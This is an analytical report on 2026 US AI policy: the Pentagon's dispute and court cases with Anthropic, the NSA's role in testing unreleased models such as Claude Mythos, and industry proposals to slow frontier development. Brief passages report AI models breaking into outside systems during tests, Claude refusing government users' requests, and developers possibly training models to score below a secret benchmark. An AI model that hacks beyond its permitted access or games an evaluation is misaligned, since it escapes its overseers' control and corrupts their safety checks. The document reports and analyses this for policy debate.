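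Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before such a designation. Michael wrote this one himself while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, so the department declared the company a security threat without the intelligence assessment its rules required. He later explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

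### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One case went to Lin in San Francisco and the other to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A provision on military purchasing, which grew out of concerns in Congress in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
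| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | The judges ruled for the Pentagon, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

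Lin had suspended the measures in March while she heard the case, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says the judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that American forces were using AI in the war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April decision "a resounding victory for military readiness".

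By the summer the government had changed its argument in California. Michael had first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. The company submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that, as the government conceded, Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She found that the government's remaining claim, that the department could not trust the company, rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism.

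Lin also noted that the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April, according to news reports she cited, the Pentagon's NSA began using Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. She did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, thought she had given too little weight to the needs of commanders. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

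The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited the dispute about the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as intended. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the majority's conclusion that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

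The two courts read some of the same events very differently. The refused requests that Lin discussed came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. On the operation, she found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier. Before Hegseth announced the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Lin wanted evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its product, while Katsas thought uncertainty about whether it would work when needed was serious enough. The wording of the 2018 law probably made that position easier to accept. His reasoning is the more persuasive on why a military might avoid Claude, but it is less persuasive on why the Pentagon needed the label. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic loses legal fight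 to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer had told the judges in May that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not suit its needs.

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, filed another with a research institute. They objected to how the Pentagon had treated a supplier, which does not mean they supported restrictions on AI development.

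On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's order stops it from punishing contractors for unrelated business with Anthropic.

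### New suppliers and new rules

The Pentagon found other suppliers without waiting for the courts. In May 2026 it reached agreements with eight AI companies for classified networks, and Anthropic was not among them. With eight suppliers, the department has much less to lose when one of them refuses its terms.

In June Trump's NSPM-11 made a similar approach the rule for all national security agencies. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which Joe Biden had signed in October 2024. Biden had also told agencies to adopt AI quickly, but the guidance that went with his memorandum listed forbidden uses, such as taking humans out of the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, blamed Biden's memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies", which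 probably referred to Anthropic.

NSPM-11 tells agencies to get new models without delay. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reported that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could bring in advanced models quickly. The memorandum also calls for more high-security computing centres to run future systems. These centres will take years to build and will be worth less if better models do not arrive.

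The same 120-day review was meant to make it easier to buy from several companies. Having several suppliers protects the armed forces if one withdraws or fails. It offers less protection against a weakness shared by all the leading models, which is quite possible because companies may use similar training methods.

NSPM-11 bans suppliers from disabling or altering military AI without approval. The ban closely matches the fear Michael expressed in his memorandum, although Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. The government also promised not to use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, but Amodei had objected to surveillance that the law still permits. Hegseth had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the other use that Anthropic had refused, so the department would write its own limits on that use.

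By July 2026 GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users. The figure shows how widely the Pentagon has spread AI among its staff, but it counts people who used the tool once the same as those who use it all day. GAO instead counted the specific purposes for which parts of the department use AI, and officials reported 378 as of February. One is Maven, which picks out objects in images and video so that analysts know where to look.

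GAO's auditors found that oversight was understaffed and poorly organised. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is supposed to lead on the responsible use of AI across the department, while the services and agencies do most of the work. GAO recommended that the office define each participant's role in the forum where they are meant to settle problems, and how often the forum meets. It also recommended addressing the office's shortage of suitable staff, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to complete outstanding recommendations from earlier reports. These administrative failings are modest, but they matter more when the department is trying to bring in models quickly, because someone has to notice when one is unsuitable.

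The office is also less independent than it was. Until August 2025 its head reported to the deputy defence secretary. Hegseth's Pentagon then placed it under Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The official who pressed Anthropic to give up its restrictions therefore also supervises the office responsible for checking that the military uses AI safely.

### Limits on use and limits on development

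Anthropic wanted to limit how the military used an existing model, while a pause would limit which models anyone could make. If the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's conditions, the company could still have trained Mythos, and its competitors could have gone on training their own models. A pause could leave commanders free to use every model they already had for any lawful purpose, including the two that Anthropic refused.

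A general who thinks that no company should restrict an operation might therefore still accept a treaty that stopped both China and the United States from training more powerful systems. Someone could also support limits on how AI is used but oppose limits on its development. Anthropic's own conduct comes close to this, since it kept two limits on use while continuing to develop stronger models. So the dispute is poor evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to a pause. The D.C. Circuit made a related distinction when it found that the department had acted because of the refused contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

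The two kinds of limit would overlap if a company decided on its own to stop, for example by refusing to deliver its next model because it thought the model too dangerous. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, so it would lose little unless that company was well ahead. In that case, Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, would become important. The Act might help the government obtain a finished model, but it is much less clear whether the government could use it to make unwilling researchers train a new one. Hegseth never tried to use the Act against Anthropic.

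### Whether a dependent customer has to oppose a pause

The Pentagon has given itself several reasons to dislike a halt. Its strategy and NSPM-11 treat fast adoption as a goal in itself, so officials responsible for meeting the deadlines would have to explain why they were missing them. Its suppliers would lose future sales and would probably tell Congress so. Commanders who plan around next year's models would not get what they had been promised.

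The number of people who use AI is weaker evidence of how much a pause would affect the military than it looks. As Lin noted, an installed model changes only when someone replaces it, so all of GenAI.mil's users could carry on as before on the first day of a pause. The harm would come later and fall unevenly. A staff officer who summarises documents might hardly notice, while a unit that defends networks could be in serious trouble if an enemy kept improving its models. The Pentagon's real interest is in not falling behind, which depends on whether rivals stop too.

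The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that it doesn't value capability above everything else. Hegseth praised Claude, then ordered the department to stop using it because he would not accept the company's conditions. The sacrifice was limited, since he had other suppliers and six months to switch, but in this case the department put control ahead of a tool it admired.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a military user needs reliable systems even more than new ones. Michael's memorandum helps their case by describing AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". The government's lawyers argued that testing might not reveal a fault that a supplier had hidden. If so, it might also miss an unintended fault in a model from any of the eight companies with agreements. Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*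 that Michael also told a Washington audience in June that companies had to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that people could use as weapons, and named Mythos as a concern.

However, the need for reliability is a better argument for slower deployment than for slower development. An officer who doesn't trust a model can test it for longer or keep it away from weapons while laboratories continue developing new ones. Newer models may also be more dependable than old ones. Amodei objected that today's technology could not conduct autonomous warfare safely, so a military that wants autonomous weapons has a reason to hope for better models. The need for reliability supports a pause only if reliability is falling behind capability, so that each new model is harder to check than the last. A short-staffed oversight office would struggle to find out whether that is happening.

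## The NSA as examiner of unreleased models

While Hegseth was trying to stop the government from using Claude, the Pentagon's NSA was gaining influence over which AI models companies released and when. This happened because of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos.

### Claude Mythos and the question of who should test

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Mythos and models like it can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than anyone can fix them. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool. It gave a preview version to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals or foreign agencies learned of them.

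Officials had to assume that other companies would soon have similar models. On his first day in office, Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It may already have been acting as one. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos.

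The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian body in the Commerce Department, was the obvious candidate to test such models. It had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI added agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, and that a spokesperson confirmed it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

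A day earlier, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) had reported a competing plan, citing two unnamed people. It would have put the Pentagon in charge of safety testing for AI used by federal, state and local governments. Both people said the plan was well advanced, and one said work on it had begun before Mythos appeared. If so, the security establishment was already seeking a role in testing AI, and Mythos strengthened its case.

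CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The administration hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The NSA, the other candidate, is many times larger and employs people who find and exploit software flaws for a living. But CAISI published results that outside scientists could examine, and it had no use of its own for undisclosed flaws.

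Little of the argument between the two camps is public, though Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* mentions months of internal deliberation over the NSA's role in keeping American AI competitive. In the end, Trump's order of 2 June gave the NSA the most important decision, while CAISI kept its agreements with the companies.

### Why Trump dropped the 90-day draft

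An earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it at a ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, reportedly led the opposition. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites news reports that he was still instrumental in persuading Trump to wait. The center, a law and policy institute, took this as a sign that people close to the president could also step in later if they thought the testers were asking too much of the industry.

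Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. He called the change "a game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases. The length matters more in a voluntary scheme than in a compulsory one, because a company that would have to delay a release by three months while its competitors did not would be at a serious disadvantage and might well have declined to take part. But a month leaves little time to agree with the developer on how serious any flaws are and to get fixes to everyone who needs them.

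The dispute also shows how much weight Trump gave the race with China. The draft was voluntary and would not have stopped anyone from training a model, but he still treated two more months of testing as a threat to the country's lead.

### How section 3 of the order works

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up the testing scheme: the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the NSA's director, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three had to consult the Commerce Department.

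Their first task was a classified benchmark, a set of tests measuring how good a model is at hacking. They also had to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA's director makes that decision and must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The order does not list CAISI's parent institute among those to be consulted. It is somewhat unclear whether the director sets only the general threshold or also rules on each model, though Defense One reads the order as including individual models.

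The departments may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company may therefore not learn how its own model scored.

Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms that also cover confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. This period comes before the other trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as the month before public release. The public may have to wait longer, and the order sets no length for the partners' stage.

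The company and the government choose those partners together. The purpose is to let organisations that run essential services find and fix their weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The label is therefore partly a warning and partly a way to identify tools that defenders should have first.

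Under the last clause of section 3, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The clause is narrower than many accounts suggest. It prevents officials from treating the testing scheme as a licensing law, but it doesn't stop them from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did within two weeks.

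### Two interventions before the tests were ready

On 12 June the department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model that the company had released to the public. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure it complied.

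The department used its power over exports of sensitive technology. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries could get round the models' limits on finding software flaws. The NSA's benchmark was not ready, so it could hardly have been the basis for the decision. Defense One reported that the customers who temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in the dispute included parts of the NSA, the agency that was supposed to judge such models.

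Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Safety researchers use that word for getting a model to do what its developers intend, but Lutnick may have meant only that Anthropic had satisfied the government about security.

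Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved, according to an unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

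OpenAI confirmed it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The release began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the administration approved the release after CAISI ran further tests, while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was probably right that the law required no permission, but OpenAI had held back a finished model for about two weeks after officials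 asked it to, as it would have done if it had needed permission.

### The secret framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and outside observers had expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

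The next day officials briefed a small group of companies and told them that the framework would stay private, according to unnamed people cited in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies that weren't briefed worried that they could not sensibly join a scheme whose terms they didn't know. This is a problem for the government too, because a voluntary scheme offers no protection from the models of companies that stay out.

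According to Defense One, the White House also told developers in August that the scheme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a serious omission because a test before release would be most useful for those models. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 when officials became worried about it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

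Tucker reported on the confidential safety measures under discussion in the same week, and that technology companies were proposing ways to keep receiving federal contracts. The companies were discussing safety with a government that was also an important customer. Because the measures are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they cover only hacking or also loss of control.

Later that summer the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference near Washington, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies had agreed, or whether any had let the agency see a model before release. He may have been talking about using the models as well as testing them, because NSPM-11 orders the NSA to use the same models it must examine.

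Current and former officials, whom The New York Times did not name, said the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to find out how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency's interest in exploiting flaws might lead it to prefer that a model be released to the public later. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but nobody outside the government can check.

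In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another outlet's report that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing on what leading models could do. Only unnamed people described the order, but members of Congress were asking about the lack of publications by August, and the Associated Press found in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research. By then the administration had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

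CAISI still had a role, as the GPT-5.6 tests show. But it no longer published the reports that had set it apart from the NSA, and it was less independent of the White House. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House might bring it more prominence and money. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

The framework was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had a copy, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's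 cyber office then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Reports that officials rejected models

In the boldest account of the NSA's role, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (December 2026) wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He compared this to a secret system of regulation and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

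VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, named no models or sources for this claim, and he attributed the rejections to "the administration", not to the NSA. By "several" he might have meant models unknown to the public, or largely Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, whose troubles were already public. For those three, the evidence points to offices other than the NSA.

| Intervention | Who acted | Evidence |
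|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Commerce Department | Anthropic's statement, which an American official confirmed |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices | OpenAI confirmed the request; one unnamed source identified the offices |
| Extra tests before GPT-5.6's general release, July | CAISI | One unnamed source; the White House denied giving any approval |
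| Rejection or withdrawal of "several" models, dates unknown | "The administration" | VandeHei, without named sources |

The NSA could have advised on all of these without leaving a public record. The order gives it no power to stop a release, but it could tell a company that its testers had found something worrying, or take the matter to the Commerce Department, which in June had quickly made a company withdraw a model. A developer that received such a warning would have good reasons to wait and to say nothing about it. The administration would also have reasons to keep quiet, since Trump had promised not to require licences. VandeHei's account is therefore plausible, but there is too little evidence to tell how often the agency has delayed a model's release, or for how long.

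Two days after VandeHei's article, the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause code-breaking research, so its denial may not cover its handling of individual models. VandeHei approved of what he described, and thought the NSA's hidden work had almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton, the intelligence chief, to lead a task force on AI.

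### Arguments about giving the NSA this role

Christopher Koopman, the critic of the secret benchmark, also objected that only half of the scheme is voluntary. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, but a company that refused to hand over a covered model would be refusing a government that had already judged the model dangerous. After June, the company would also know that the government had other powers to use.

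For that reason, critics with very different politics complained of "de facto licensing". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted something more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the treatment of Anthropic threatened every other developer. It warned that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold up one company's release to help a competitor.

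The timing only partly supports the claim that Anthropic's example frightened OpenAI into cooperating. OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the export controls, about a month before the limited launch. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer or to keep the first group so small, and those terms came after the controls, when refusing them would have looked much riskier.

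The order also doesn't specify what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers have finished, or if the company disagrees with their findings, as the Brennan Center pointed out. The company could formally go ahead with the release, but it might have to guess how officials would react, which would be harder for a smaller developer without Altman's access to cabinet members.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, pointed out that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good or see who is shaping the framework. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly argues for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. If the NSA clears a model that later helps someone shut down a hospital, outsiders may never learn whether the agency's test was poor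 or officials ignored the result.

The main defence of the NSA's role is practical. VandeHei wrote that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to attack the best models to find weaknesses, or to deal with a sudden encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at the agency's Maryland headquarters, although nobody has said how many of them test AI. Their security clearances also help, because someone who knows which attacks work against a foreign military network can judge a model's skill better than someone working from published examples, and few civilian scientists are allowed access to that information.

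The claim that only the NSA can do this work is a fair description of the government in 2026, but the administration helped to create that situation. It cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all the agency's senior career officials. CAISI has a tiny budget and no permanent head. The Treasury, which shares responsibility for the scheme, knows about threats to banks but, in the Brennan Center's view, lacks the expertise to lead on AI. The NSA mostly escaped the cuts, though it lost senior leaders in a political purge in 2025. CAISI might have become a second examiner with more money, which OpenAI asked policymakers to provide. The claim is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6, unless those tests were superficial.

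Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the framework secret. A published test would give information to foreign agencies, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold without making it safer. Publishing the rules on how long a review lasts, who may take part and how a company can object carries neither risk. A columnist at Semafor offered a different excuse, that the government has no developed evaluation method to hide yet. That may be true, but it makes delaying a company's product based on the results harder to justify.

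The order's focus on hacking is a bigger problem for campaigners who worry about loss of control, although hacking skill has some bearing on their concern. A model acting outside its instructions could use that skill to get into computers it was not meant to reach, and by August companies had disclosed a number of incidents in which their models had hacked into outside systems. But a benchmark of how well a model hacks when told to does not show how likely it is to hack without being told. Two models could differ greatly in that likelihood and still get the same score, and therefore the same label from the NSA.

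Another problem is that the government's 30 days count back from the date a company plans to give the model to its partners. A company that kept a powerful model for its own researchers, perhaps to help build the next one, would have no such date. It could still ask for an assessment, but nothing in the scheme would prompt it to hand the model over. Delaying one release also doesn't stop the company from training a stronger model in the meantime.

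## The September 2026 slowdown proposals and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies proposed slowing the development of new models. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, publicly rejected the idea, and days later Trump put him in charge of a new task force on AI.

### What the company leaders proposed

Dario Amodei of Anthropic started the discussion with an essay published over the weekend of 12 and 13 September. He called for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve. Connor Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed within a day. Martin is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who previously helped run the Treasury committee that screens foreign investment for security risks.

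The executives worried mainly about self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without relying on people. Each new model might then arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to find out whether it was safe. Amodei argued that new models need more time for proper evaluation, according to Riley's (2026) summary of the proposal in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*.

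The alarm came partly from a series of incidents that summer in which models broke into outside systems during tests. More than 1,000 laboratory employees had also signed an open letter, which contributed to the executives' proposals. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. The laboratories compete hard for such people, so executives had a practical reason to take their worries seriously.

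Amodei asked for a slower pace, not a halt. Martin attributed this preference to fatalism in the industry, where people tend to assume that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible. If so, an indefinite pause would be impractical, but a slowdown might add just enough delay for people to get safeguards right. But the same reasoning would also support a temporary pause, such as the six-month halt the Future of Life Institute requested in its 2023 letter, because that would gain time too.

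The executives called for a slowdown but were less clear about committing to one themselves. Martin compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each fears that the other will cheat. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose customers to OpenAI, and OpenAI might build the dangerous model anyway. OpenAI would face the same problem if it slowed down alone. Each company therefore wanted some assurance that the other would not take advantage. A public promise provides little assurance, because a company can train a model for months before anyone outside notices.

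A government could solve part of this problem by imposing the same limit on every American company and checking that each one obeyed it. The companies would have difficulty doing this by themselves because they would have to trust each other and could violate competition law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

A slowdown would also be expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the essay. Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, though that would not in itself delay model training. Martin cited a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. A president considering a slowdown would therefore have to consider a possible fall in investment as well as China.

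### How security officials responded

Clayton dismissed the proposal on CNBC on 30 September, saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." He called AI a national security issue and later told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The intelligence agencies had made much the same argument in their March threat assessment.

This is a strong objection to a slowdown that only American companies observe. If Chinese laboratories kept working, the United States could lose its lead and still face whatever danger Amodei had in mind. The objection is much weaker against a slowdown that China joined, or one short enough to leave the United States ahead. In the remarks Riley quoted, Clayton did not estimate how large the American lead is or how much of it a few more months of testing would use up, and he would need both estimates to judge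 whether a short slowdown would leave the United States ahead.

Clayton and Amodei were also talking about different risks. Clayton was worried about coming second, while Amodei was worried that developers might be unable to control the system they built, in which case finishing first would be no advantage. An official could accept everything Clayton said about China and still want to know whether the winner could control its own system.

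Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, had a further reason for caution. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places him and David Sacks in a camp that fears a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition among frontier companies. The fear is reasonable, since a slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect them from newcomers. However, the fall in AI stocks suggested that those companies had a lot to lose from the proposal, at least in the short run. Michael had also spent much of the year in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which probably made him less receptive to an idea from its chief executive.

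Martin was more sympathetic. He took the danger of self-improvement seriously and hoped a slower pace would leave time for safeguards, although he thought the companies' incentives made a slowdown hard to achieve. Anthropic had also just reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help someone build biological weapons. Martin called this "exactly the kind of misuse" he had worried about in government.

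His argument about loss of control is less careful. He wrote that if models become more capable than the people who train them, those people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. That is not true by definition. Employers often direct people who are better at the work than they are, because employers control the pay and can dismiss them. Researchers are trying to find out whether people could keep similar control over much more capable AI.

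### The voluntary accord

Trump met the companies' leaders at the end of September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and kept the United States on a path of self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

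The accord addressed some of the same worries as Amodei's essay, but the reported commitments don't limit how quickly the companies may train better models. They also don't resolve the prisoner's dilemma. An auditor might tell Anthropic's board that its controls are weak, but the board would still feel pressure to keep pace if it knew that OpenAI was about to release a new model.

Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, thinks the accord has more force than it appears to. Curi reported that Kupor and other officials believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary government oversight. Once a board has received a written warning, a company that tells investors there is no problem may indeed face lawsuits or an investigation. But securities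 law mainly protects investors from being misled. A company that openly disclosed a serious danger, including one to people who aren't investors, could probably keep developing the model without breaking that law.

### The Force and its charter

Gold (2026), in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting*, reported that as of 29 September it was unclear whether naming an AI czar and forming a government task force were White House priorities. On 4 October Trump announced both on social media, naming Clayton czar and chair of the new "Super Intelligence Force".

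The Super Intelligence Force's name is misleading, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The previous week, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence. The name therefore does not show that anyone in the Force expects the hypothetical systems that campaigners want to prevent.

Clayton has three vice chairs: Michael, Kupor, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Vice President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state and national security adviser, and Sacks were due to advise from outside the government. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press'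 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

This gives Clayton more direct access to the president than he has through the National Security Council, where he has no vote. It also puts him between two camps. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles had privately pushed for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models that the Commerce Department manages. Unnamed sources told her that the department had by then reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Michael and Sacks are more suspicious of new rules. Because Wiles receives the Force's work, supporters of oversight are represented at a senior level, but they were arguing for reviews of finished models, a much weaker measure than a slowdown.

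Trump said the Force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its charter, as Riley quoted it, requires the group to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is companies gaining influence over the rules meant to restrain them. The phrase probably reflects the suspicion that Amodei and his rivals wanted regulation for their own benefit. In Kupor's summary, the president's instructions were that nothing should hold up innovation and that the country must stay ahead while finding a safe path.

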